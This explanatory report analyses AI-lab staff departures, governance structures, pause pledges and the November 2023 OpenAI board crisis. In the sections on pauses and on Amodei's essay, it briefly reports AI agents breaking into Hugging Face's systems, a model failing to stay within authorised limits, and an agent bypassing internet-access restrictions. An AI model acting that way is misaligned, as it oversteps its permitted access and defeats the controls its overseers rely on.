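- **May:** Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, left and founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team with him, went to Anthropic.
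- **August:** John Schulman, another co-founder, also went to Anthropic. He moved to Thinking Machines Lab early the next year.
- **September:** Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice-president of research, announced their exits on the same day. Murati and Zoph became co-founders of Thinking Machines Lab.
- **November:** Lilian Weng, the vice-president of research and safety, left and later became another of its co-founders.
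- **December:** News emerged that Alec Radford, the first author of the original GPT paper, was leaving to do independent research.

If these people had been irreplaceable, OpenAI's models should have fallen behind, but there is no sign of that in Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The best score was 125.8 when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and 142.3 with its o1 model in December 2024. It reached 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI raised the record by 16.5 points in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1 and by 24.7 points in the next 21 months.

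The comparison is rough, partly because Epoch AI's scores vary slightly between editions of the index. The departures did not make OpenAI faster. Epoch AI found that the field's best score began rising faster around April 2024, before most of these people left, so the causes probably affected several labs. OpenAI's workforce also grew almost sixfold between late 2023 and March 2026, so it could have hired many people for every senior researcher it lost.

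Nobody can observe how good OpenAI's models would have been if everyone had stayed. The leavers' earlier work also kept helping the company, just as dead scientists' last ideas seem to have helped their co-authors for several years. But models change much faster than medical research does, and by September 2026 most of these people had been gone from OpenAI for about two years, so a large loss of capability should probably have been visible by then. A loss as modest as the one Azoulay and colleagues found among co-authors would be impossible to detect in a single company's scores.

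The index also leaves out work that does not make models more capable. Soon after Sutskever and Leike resigned, OpenAI dissolved their team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. So a lab can keep setting records even if a departure ends or weakens one of its research programmes.

### Meta, xAI and Thinking Machines Lab

Meta is the lab most likely to have suffered serious damage from departures. Fourteen people wrote the February 2023 paper on Llama, Meta's first widely used large language model. Business Insider counted only three of them still at the company by May 2025. Five had gone to Mistral AI, a French lab that two of them co-founded, and others had joined Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft, Cohere and Thinking Machines Lab.

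Meta's models did not get worse immediately. Llama 3 was generally well received when Meta released it in April 2024, though more than half of the fourteen had already left. Llama 4 disappointed many developers a year later, and Meta began making its record offers to outside researchers that summer. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from the new team under Alexandr Wang, Axios reported.

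The delay fits the idea that a team can rely for a while on what its former members knew. But Meta had also changed the design of its models and reorganised its AI groups, and either change could explain a bad year. Some researchers may have left because they already thought Meta's AI work was going wrong, in which case their departures would have been a symptom of the problem.

**xAI** lost founders even faster without dropping out of the leading group. Elon Musk started the company in 2023 with eleven co-founders. Kyle Kosic returned to OpenAI in 2024, Christian Szegedy left for a start-up in early 2025, and Igor Babuschkin left that August to set up an investment firm. Greg Yang reduced his role in early 2026 after a diagnosis of Lyme disease, and Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba announced in February that they were leaving. By then, half of the original twelve had left or stepped back.

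xAI still released Grok 4 in July 2025 and Grok 4.6 in August 2026, and Epoch AI counts it among the top five labs. Musk was the founder who stayed, and he controlled the company and could raise the money for its very large data centres. If xAI had a single point of failure, it was probably Musk rather than any of the researchers who founded it with him.

**Thinking Machines Lab** is much smaller, so each departure should matter more. Of its 42 original employees, 13 have left, including three of the six co-founders, according to Dagens PS's *Hajpade startupen tappar medgrundare*, citing Business Insider. The co-founder count appears to leave out Weng, whose departure would make it four. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in 2025, and Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

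Weng announced her own departure in July 2026. She said she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life, and that the workload had become unsustainable. She had considered a smaller role but concluded it would not suit her. Constantin (2026) reported in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* that within days she had rejoined OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.

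Weng's illness is a little like the hospital stays in the Danish study. *刚刚，北大校友翁荔官宣离职，AI 时代最好的对齐是照顾好自己*, by the Chinese outlet 爱范儿 (2026), reports that she had to take sick leave while the company was rushing to finish Inkling, its first model with downloadable weights. Inkling came out a few days before she resigned, so the company finished it despite her absences and the earlier loss of three co-founders. But the company had no earlier model of the same kind to compare with Inkling, and nobody can say whether a complete team would have finished sooner or built something better.

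Her career also shows that a lab can rehire someone it has lost. She built OpenAI's safety systems team from nothing to more than 80 people, left in 2024, and returned less than two years later. Zoph and Metz had already made the same move back from Thinking Machines Lab. OpenAI lost their work while they were away, but it gained whatever they had learned there.

### Harm to a firm and harm to the field

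Suppose a researcher's work is worth 10 a year to her present lab. At a rival it would be worth only 9 at first, because she would have to learn new systems and get used to new colleagues. If she moves, her old lab loses 10, the rival gains 9 and the field loses 1. Her old lab may lose more if the rival uses her work to win over the old lab's customers. If she is instead more productive at the rival, the field gains.

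The smaller loss, the 1 in this example, depends partly on whether teams stay together. Baghai, Silva and Ye, in *Teams and Bankruptcy*, studied American inventors whose employers went bankrupt. Inventors who depended heavily on teamwork produced fewer and less influential patents afterwards. But people who had worked together were likely to move to the same new firm, and those who did became more productive.

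AI researchers often move in groups too. Anthropic's founders had worked together at OpenAI, and Murati recruited 20 people from there before announcing her company. Mistral released its first model in September 2023, only a few months after its founding, and reported that it outperformed a version of Llama 2 nearly twice its size. Its founders must have learned much of what they knew about building such models at Meta. Meta's loss of several of its best people gave the field a capable new lab.

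New labs may also try ideas that the old one would have rejected, much as outsiders brought new research into a subfield after its star scientist died. But starting an AI lab takes far more money than a biologist needs, and only a few well-known leavers can probably raise it. Those who can't will usually join another large lab, where they may face the same priorities and commercial pressures as before.

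The field loses much more when someone stops working altogether. In July 2026 Fidji Simo, a senior executive at OpenAI, gave up her full-time role for a part-time advisory one because of a chronic illness. Her absence brought no obvious benefit to any other lab. Google DeepMind's reported bans on joining a rival have a similar effect while they last, because the field loses the work of someone able and willing to do it.

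## Can one lab's leaders decide for the whole field?

A researcher who quits usually takes her skills to another lab, which limits the harm to the field. A chief executive's decision could affect the field more if other labs copy it or cannot make up for it. Its effect also depends on who controls each lab.

### Who can dismiss the chief executive?

| Lab | Who appoints and dismisses its head | Who controls them |
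|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints and removes the directors |
| Anthropic | The company's board | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three |
| Google DeepMind | The management and board of Alphabet, Google's parent | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, hold just over half of the votes |
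| Meta | The company's board | Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, holds about 61% of the votes |
| xAI | The management and board of SpaceX | Elon Musk, its founder and chief executive, holds most of the votes |

OpenAI adopted its current structure in October 2025. Until then, a nonprofit controlled a company whose investors could earn only a limited return. The restructuring removed the limit and made the company a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance a stated social purpose against shareholders' profit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. Later fundraising has diluted those stakes, but the Foundation keeps control because it alone can appoint the company's directors.

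The attorneys general of Delaware and California attached conditions to the deal. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model, and its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board. But most of the Foundation's other directors, including Altman, also joined the company's board, so in many disputes they would be overseeing themselves. Formal powers also have limits, since OpenAI's board had the authority to dismiss Altman in November 2023 but could not keep him out.

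Anthropic's trust has five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, notes that directors chosen by the trust became a majority of the board only in April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan. The trust can both elect and remove these directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share listing. Four directors chosen by the trust could therefore dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive even if all seven founders objected.

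The votes of Anthropic's founders do not count in the trust's elections, so the founders could replace the directors elected that way only with the employees' help. If the trust and the founders disagreed about who should run the company, Anthropic's staff might have the deciding vote, which OpenAI's staff did not have in 2023.

Google and Amazon each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic at the listing price, but their shares carry no ordinary votes. They still have influence because Anthropic rents computing power from both and competes with both. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists the risk that cloud providers could favour their own AI products when setting prices or allocating computing capacity.

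Control is simpler at the other three labs. Zuckerberg and Musk can each outvote every other shareholder, so either man could soon replace a board that dismissed him. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind but does not control it. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021.

### What if Anthropic's founders left?

Anthropic's prospectus lists the possible loss of key staff as a risk, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This is weak evidence of unusual dependence, since most companies that sell shares include a similar warning. Meta, for example, warns investors in its annual reports that losing Zuckerberg could harm the business, and mentions his combat sports and recreational flying.

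A less common warning in the filing is about Amodei's reputation. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) counts it among the filing's five most striking risks. A chief executive's reputation can damage a company even if the executive stays. Jensen Huang's brief resignation from Nvidia suggests that investors are right to worry.

The rules on the founders' special share are more informative than either warning because they specify how many founders Anthropic can lose before control changes hands. If fewer than three remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins. Anthropic then cancels the founders' share and the employees' special voting shares without payment when the transition ends, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

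Five of the seven founders would have to leave before this happened, and the process would take about 18 months. If only Amodei left, the other founders would still control ordinary shareholder votes. If the process were completed, the trust would still elect most of the directors, and the founders and employees could no longer overrule it. Thezvi thinks the trust is sound for governing a company but doubts that it is sound for AI safety. On that view, the founders' departure could change Anthropic's priorities even if the trust did its job well.

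Anthropic cannot rely on money to keep its founders. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder held between 241 million and 246 million shares, including some options, at the end of September. Each holding was worth at least $20 billion at the listing price of $83 a share. The founders must wait up to a year before selling, according to The Tech Portal, but that restriction does not stop them from resigning.

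### When a rival takes over the work

Controlling a lab is less useful for stopping a dangerous or immoral project if another lab will do it instead. People use this replacement argument to justify taking a military contract, training a more capable model or staying in a job they dislike. Its strength depends on how likely a replacement is, how soon it would come and how good it would be.

Suppose a customer wants a project that would last 36 months, and one lab refuses. If there is a 90% chance that an equally good rival will start three months later, the refusal prevents an average of 6.3 months of work (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 36), or about 18% of the project. If instead only one other lab could do the work, and there is a 50% chance that it would accept and start nine months later, the refusal prevents an average of 22.5 months, or about 63%.

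Many contracts resemble the first case. For example, Palantir took over work on Project Maven after Google gave it up. A replacement can still be slower, more expensive or less capable, and then a refusal has more effect than the percentages imply. A replacement can also be worse for the people who objected, if the new supplier accepts conditions that the first would have rejected.

The argument is weaker for a capability that only one firm has. If that firm pauses, the next advance is delayed by the length of the pause or the length of its lead, whichever is shorter, provided its nearest rival does not speed up. A three-month pause by a lab that is six months ahead delays the advance by three months. If the lab is only one month ahead, the same pause delays the advance by one month and then puts the rival in front.

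In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software, so that they could repair their systems first. No rival could immediately offer a comparable model. In September, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, which it described as the best model for cybersecurity, so Anthropic's lead lasted five months at most. OpenAI also withheld Astra's most advanced cyber abilities from the public. Public access to such abilities therefore stayed restricted after Anthropic's lead ended, but only because a second company made a similar choice.

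Another weakness of the replacement argument is that every lab can use it. If five labs would each rather refuse a project but expect one of the others to accept, all five may be willing to take it. Each would be right about its rivals, and all would be worse off than if they had agreed to refuse. Such an agreement would solve the problem in a way that one lab's refusal would not.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

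In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. It removed that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages severe risks. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic justified its new policy with the replacement argument. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told *TIME* that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped alone while competitors raced ahead. The policy also fits the fact that a lab cannot delay the frontier by pausing unless it is ahead. But a lab without a lead can still avoid causing an accident itself, which was part of the original promise's value.

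The other labs had little reason to follow, because some had already given themselves grounds not to. In April 2025, OpenAI had said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind had written that some of its protections would do much less good unless the whole industry adopted them.

Labs still paused work after Anthropic's change. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had suspended part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It later shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training that summer. These decisions followed incidents and failed tests, and it is hard to see how Anthropic's old promise would have made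 them more or less likely.

Anthropic probably had more influence when it made the promise than when it withdrew it. OpenAI published a similar policy three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind did so the following May. That month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a limit they had set. Governments had been pressing the labs for such policies since before the first AI safety summit in 2023, so some would have appeared anyway, but Anthropic gave its rivals a working example to copy.

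Withdrawing the pledge to pause did not undo that influence. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, whatever Anthropic's own policy contains. But the law lets each company decide what to promise, so it does not restore the pledge.

### Meta closes its best model

For some years, Meta was the best-known supplier of open-weight models. It let other companies use Llama 2 commercially in July 2023, and a year later Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open AI. In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark but did not release its weights.

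If Meta had been decisive, its switch should have made open-weight models scarcer or stopped them from improving, but Chinese companies had begun to replace it well before then. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and Alibaba and Moonshot AI also published strong models that year. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025. All of these releases came months before Muse Spark, so they were not a response to it.

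Companies kept releasing open-weight models after April 2026. By September, the highest-scoring ones on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability came from Xiaomi, Z.ai and Moonshot AI. Even Meta released a new open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August. Meta's switch may have mattered more to organisations that wanted an American model, since the best replacements were Chinese. It might also have encouraged other companies to keep their best models closed, but many already did.

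Meta had much more influence when it opened its models. DeepSeek's first large language model largely followed Llama's design, and thousands of developers built on Meta's weights. Other groups had released open models before Llama, but few could match Meta's spending. Meta could not undo any of this in 2026, because anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep them.

A single lab that favours openness can decide for the whole field by releasing a model, because its rivals cannot recall it. Withholding a model works only if every other lab also holds back, since a rival can release a similar one.

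### Amodei asks the industry to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that another year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers spent it on making AI systems safer, according to Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators:** Labs would let outside specialists work inside them and check their models and practices.
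- **Industry coordination:** Labs would agree on how fast to advance.
- **International cooperation:** Governments would work together on the same problem.

In thezvi's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. This is because no lab appears to be a year or two ahead of its nearest rival, so one that slowed down alone could fall behind. Thezvi judged that Anthropic fell behind in the third quarter of 2026 and regained the lead with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and expected OpenAI's next models to challenge that lead again.

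Altman soon agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Musk posted that Amodei was right but did not commit xAI to anything. Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

OpenAI might have admitted outside evaluators without the essay. It had already let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face attack, and they published their findings in August. Three days before the essay, it had called for mandatory national safety rules. But the timing and wording of Altman's promise make it likely that Amodei at least influenced when OpenAI acted and what it offered. Matching the promise was also easy. Evaluators take up staff time and may find embarrassing problems, but a company can admit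 them without falling behind its competitors.

There is less evidence that the essay slowed anyone down. Later in September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, but did so after an agent had bypassed restrictions on its internet access. On 29 September six companies, including the owners of all five top labs, signed a voluntary agreement with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei's essay may have contributed, but so may the summer's incidents. The agreement did not set a pace for AI development.

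When Anthropic listed its shares in November, Amodei went further than the essay. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as promising to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems are safe. He also said it would "not bend to either business or political pressure". His promise is compatible with the prospectus if he meant delaying a particular model that Anthropic did not trust, rather than slowing down to give the field more time. He did not say what evidence would cause a delay, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether he had kept the promise.

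The founders have enough votes to resist shareholders who object to a delay, and Anthropic has enough money for a short one. At the end of September, it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice the $69.8 billion it owed over the next 12 months for computing and other commitments. Its listing then raised another $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), although a small part went to existing shareholders. Anthropic could also keep selling its current models while it delayed new ones.

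Anthropic would find a long delay much harder to afford. Its commitments total about $895 billion, and it has to pay most of its computing costs whether or not customers keep buying. Thezvi also notes that Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. That plan gives Anthropic a strong reason to wait for others to slow down first.

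### When is a firm decisive?

A firm's action is decisive when rivals cannot reverse or replace it before its effects become permanent. Meta's early Llama releases came close to that standard, but its later switch to a closed model did not. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos were decisive for a few months. Amodei's essay made Anthropic prominent in the debate about slowing down and probably won a promise from OpenAI, but the decision still depends on several companies and governments.

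A lab can also affect the whole field by causing an accident, whether or not it leads the others. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if its own models did no harm. Other labs' good conduct cannot undo such an incident, so the replacement argument does not excuse a careless lab.

Some of the firms with the most influence over the field are not labs. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the advanced chips that Nvidia and Google design for AI, and Anthropic's prospectus identifies dependence on TSMC as a major weakness. If one lab stopped training models, the other four could continue, but if TSMC's factories stopped, all five would soon struggle to get new chips.

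## What did the November 2023 OpenAI crisis show?

OpenAI's directors formally had unusual freedom to dismiss a chief executive. They ran a charity, which OpenAI (2023) described as the governing body for all its activities, and no investor could vote them out. They dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Less than five days later they agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats.

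The board had six members before the dismissal. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three came from outside: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, of a Georgetown University research centre; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The outside members would have a majority if Sutskever sided with them.

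Sutskever had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record of the sworn testimony he gave in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He waited until most of the directors were no longer obviously friendly with Altman, which happened in 2023 when several directors left for unrelated reasons.

### From Altman's dismissal to his return

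On the evening of Thursday 16 November, the four directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, about their plan and that she would become interim chief executive the next day. They told Altman at noon Pacific time on Friday. Murati had called Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, only 10 to 15 minutes earlier, according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 documents from Musk's case.

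The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours. Jakub Pachocki, a senior research leader, and a few other researchers also resigned. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that weekend that many more employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too. Sutskever testified that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

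By Saturday, Altman and the directors were discussing his return. OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would not survive without him and that letting it be destroyed would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Her reply made sense for a charity whose purpose was to benefit humanity rather than to preserve a company, but it alarmed people who worked at OpenAI.

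The directors also spoke to Anthropic's leaders that weekend about a merger in which Anthropic would take over running OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the idea and remembered the other directors as more supportive, especially Toner. Toner publicly denied this, as Marketing AI Institute reports, and also denied arranging the call. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Sutskever could not identify. One may have been Microsoft, whose 2019 investment gave it an effective veto over any merger.

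By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had the papers ready for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., where Altman's team could work. That night, most of OpenAI's employees, including Murati, publicly declared their support for Altman and Brockman, according to SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*.

On Sunday, Murati told a director that she planned to rehire Altman and Brockman. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, who had long argued for a more cautious approach to AI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then announced that his company would hire Altman, Brockman and colleagues who wanted to join them.

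OpenAI's staff published their letter on Monday. Sutskever signed it and apologised for his part in the dismissal. The three outside directors still refused to resign and were prepared to find out whether employees would really leave, according to *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. Meanwhile, investors explored legal action against the directors.

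The two sides settled late on Tuesday 21 November, California time. Altman returned as chief executive but not as a director. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair of a new three-person board with Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, and D'Angelo. Altman also accepted an investigation into the events that led to his dismissal.

### How the letter reached 747 signatures

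The signatories wrote that they could not work for people who lacked "competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees". They demanded that every director resign and that the board reinstate Altman and Brockman and appoint new independent directors, such as Taylor. Otherwise they might move to Microsoft, which they said had assured them of jobs for everyone.

The number of signatures rose throughout Monday. The journalist Kara Swisher posted an early copy with about 500 names. Zahn (2023), in *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit*, reported nearly 600. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI crumbles in just three days* (2023), Lilian Weng, then at OpenAI, put the number at 650, and her colleague Will Depue later put it at 730. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees had signed.

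This growth fits Granovetter's threshold model, in which people join a protest once enough others have done so. When the early copy appeared, about 270 employees had not signed, and roughly nine in ten of them signed within the day. If each person had followed only their own opinion, we would expect the late signatories to have been less enthusiastic and more of them to have held out. But staff had organised the letter overnight, so many late signatories may just have been asleep. The totals alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

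The show of support on Saturday night is better evidence for the model. It let OpenAI's employees see most of the company take Altman's side in public, at little risk to themselves, so by Monday hardly anyone had to wonder whether they would be signing the letter alone.

Signing was also much safer than most workplace protest. Murati, the chief operating officer Brad Lightcap and the co-founder John Schulman all signed, so employees who signed were siding with their own managers. Only three directors and a chief executive on his first day had reason to punish them. Anyone who expected Altman to return might have felt safer signing than refusing.

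Wccftech's *OpenAI employees did not want to work for Microsoft* relays a Business Insider report that some employees felt pressure to sign. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that staff had heard of only two possible outcomes, Altman's return or the company's destruction, and that some people feared retaliation if they opposed him and he came back.

According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified at the 2026 trial of Musk's case that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Her account was second-hand, and calling people to win their support is not the same as threatening them. None of these accounts shows how many signatories felt pressured, but if even a modest number did, the 97% signing rate overstates how many employees wanted Altman back.

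### What staff stood to lose

Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was leading a tender offer for employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was due to close in early December, and the buyers had not yet sent the money. Fortune (2023) judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, which carried a Bloomberg report, said more cautiously that Thrive was going ahead on the assumption that Altman would return, and that his absence could put the sale at risk.

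Other ways to sell shares were disappearing too. A week earlier, private sellers were offering blocks of OpenAI shares at prices that valued the company at more than $100 billion. That market dried up on the day of the dismissal. Some investors considered writing down their holdings to zero, apparently to put pressure on the board.

A typical equity package was worth $2 million over four years, on top of a base salary that usually started at $300,000, according to Best of AI's *OpenAI employees really, really did not want to go work for Microsoft*, a summary of the Business Insider report. Many packages had grown with OpenAI's valuation, which had been below $30 billion early in 2023. Microsoft estimated that hiring the whole team and matching its pay and unvested equity would cost about $25 billion. That is about $32 million per employee, although senior people with very large stakes must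 have raised the average.

Sutskever had more money at stake than almost anyone when the board dismissed Altman. He held $4 billion in vested shares, according to *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026). He voted for the dismissal anyway, and later testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity. Calcalist reports that he said he changed sides because he thought the company would otherwise be destroyed. An employee who was counting on the December sale to buy a house may have worried more about losing equity.

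The New York Times reported in February 2024 that OpenAI had completed the sale despite the crisis, at a valuation of at least $80 billion.

### Would they really have gone to Microsoft?

Several current and former employees told Business Insider that the threat to leave for Microsoft had been a bluff. They thought Microsoft was slow and bureaucratic, and some doubted that it would keep its verbal promise to match their pay (DailyAI, *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*, 2023).

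People may take an option they dislike if everybody else takes it. For example, an employee might have shares that will be worth $6 million if Altman returns. She expects to get only $3 million from Microsoft, because she doubts its promise. If her colleagues stay at OpenAI under Shear, her shares might still be worth $4 million, but if they all leave, the shares will be worth almost nothing. She would therefore stay or leave depending on what her colleagues did. Even if every employee had felt this way, and could truthfully say that nobody wanted to work for Microsoft, most of them could still have ended up there.

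They also had other places to go. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned. Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI start-up Inflection, publicly invited them to join him. Pachocki and the others who resigned on Friday, before the letter, had already shown that some people would leave.

The signatories' threat to leave was credible enough to do serious damage, even if a complete move to Microsoft was unlikely. If one in five of the 747 had left, OpenAI would have lost about 150 people, probably including many of its most sought-after researchers. Customers were also losing confidence in the company while the dispute continued, and more than 100 of them contacted Anthropic, according to a report by The Information, cited by The Decoder.

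### What the directors knew

The directors said little publicly beyond their finding that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in TheWrap, *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*). They had much more evidence than they shared with the staff.

Sutskever had written the outside directors a 52-page memo at the request of one or more of them. In it he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He sent it in a form that would disappear, because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions.

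Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that, in evidence played at the trial, she said Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite. Yet she signed the letter that demanded his return. Toner complained that Murati had not explained to her team her own part in the decision. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind", according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*.

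The outside directors also had complaints. Toner and McCauley learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from social media. Altman countered that ChatGPT was a research preview of existing technology and that the board had discussed a chat product for months, but he acknowledged that he probably had not emailed the directors about the launch. McCauley testified that the directors had come to doubt whether they could trust what Altman told them.

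A serious weakness in the case against Altman was that Sutskever had relied heavily on Murati and had not spoken to several of the people whose experiences he described. When a lawyer asked why, he said it had not occurred to him. One allegation was that Altman had misrepresented whether the GPT-4 Turbo model needed a review by OpenAI's deployment safety board. Sutskever admitted that he had not really known whether Altman supported or opposed that review. But Murati testified that Altman had said the model did not need one, so the allegation did not depend on Sutskever alone.

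GPT-4 Turbo also helps explain why people disagree about whether Altman's dismissal was about safety. *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* (Meyer, 2023) quotes Shear as writing that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". This is compatible with McCauley's evidence, because directors who doubted their chief executive's word could worry that they were unable to oversee safety, even if they did not oppose a particular model.

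### The review and the trial

OpenAI (2023) announced that the new board had given the investigation to the law firm WilmerHale, with Taylor and Summers supervising. The lawyers interviewed directors, executives and other witnesses and examined more than 30,000 documents. They finished in March 2024, and OpenAI published only a summary.

According to that summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. The lawyers concluded that the directors had acted within their powers but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. They also criticised the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

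Sutskever independently supported the criticism of the process, testifying that the board had rushed because it was inexperienced. The finding about Altman's conduct is harder for outsiders to assess because they cannot read the evidence behind it. Taylor and Summers also owed their seats to a settlement that Altman had helped negotiate. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. Altman's part in the settlement does not make the review wrong, but it is a good reason to want more than a summary.

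Musk's lawsuit made much more of the evidence public. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that he accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable mission, and sought $150 billion in damages and an end to its for-profit structure. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that he had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the judge adopted this advisory verdict and dismissed his claims. She also dismissed his claim against Microsoft.

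Musk's lawsuit ended before the jurors could consider the merits, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. So no court has decided whether Altman misled the board or whether the directors were right to dismiss him. The evidence is also partial. GeekWire notes that Musk's side selected the January exhibits to support his claims. Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified, and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

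### Why did the board give in?

Some people think the staff revolt corrected a badly explained decision. The directors gave employees one vague sentence of explanation, and Nadella testified that he never received a more specific reason either. The signatories complained about this in their letter. The flaws in Sutskever's memo and the lawyers' criticism of the process suggest that the signatories were right to distrust how the board reached its decision.

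The board gave a poor explanation for firing Altman, but the decision could still have been correct. The employees could see that the board was handling the crisis badly, but they had not seen the memo and were poorly placed to judge whether Altman had been honest with the board. Their letter demanded his return and the directors' resignation rather than the evidence. Murati, who had supplied much of that evidence, also signed it.

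A less flattering explanation is that employees protected their equity and disabled a safety check. The pending share sale gave nearly everyone a reason to want the same quick outcome, even those with no strong opinion of Altman. This motive better explains why almost all employees signed the letter than how the letter began. Researchers had begun to resign within hours of the dismissal, and quitting was a poor way to protect unvested shares. Loyalty to Altman and Brockman, or anger at the board, better explains those first resignations.

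The staff weakened the board as a check on the chief executive, whatever their motives. Toner and McCauley lost their seats, and any later director would know what had happened when the board last used its main power. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for advanced AI, testified that she worried about the new directors' lack of comparable safety experience. OpenAI dissolved her team in late 2024. Nobody can show that the old board would have kept it, and the company was becoming more commercial anyway.

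Others think Microsoft's offer was decisive because it changed the likely result of a mass resignation. If the staff had scattered among several firms, the directors could have seen OpenAI's collapse as slowing the race to build powerful AI, and perhaps as consistent with their mission. But if most of the staff moved to Microsoft together, they would continue the same work, probably under Altman, at a company the charity did not control. A board that cared only about safety would have had good reason to prefer Altman's return to OpenAI, especially with new directors and an investigation.

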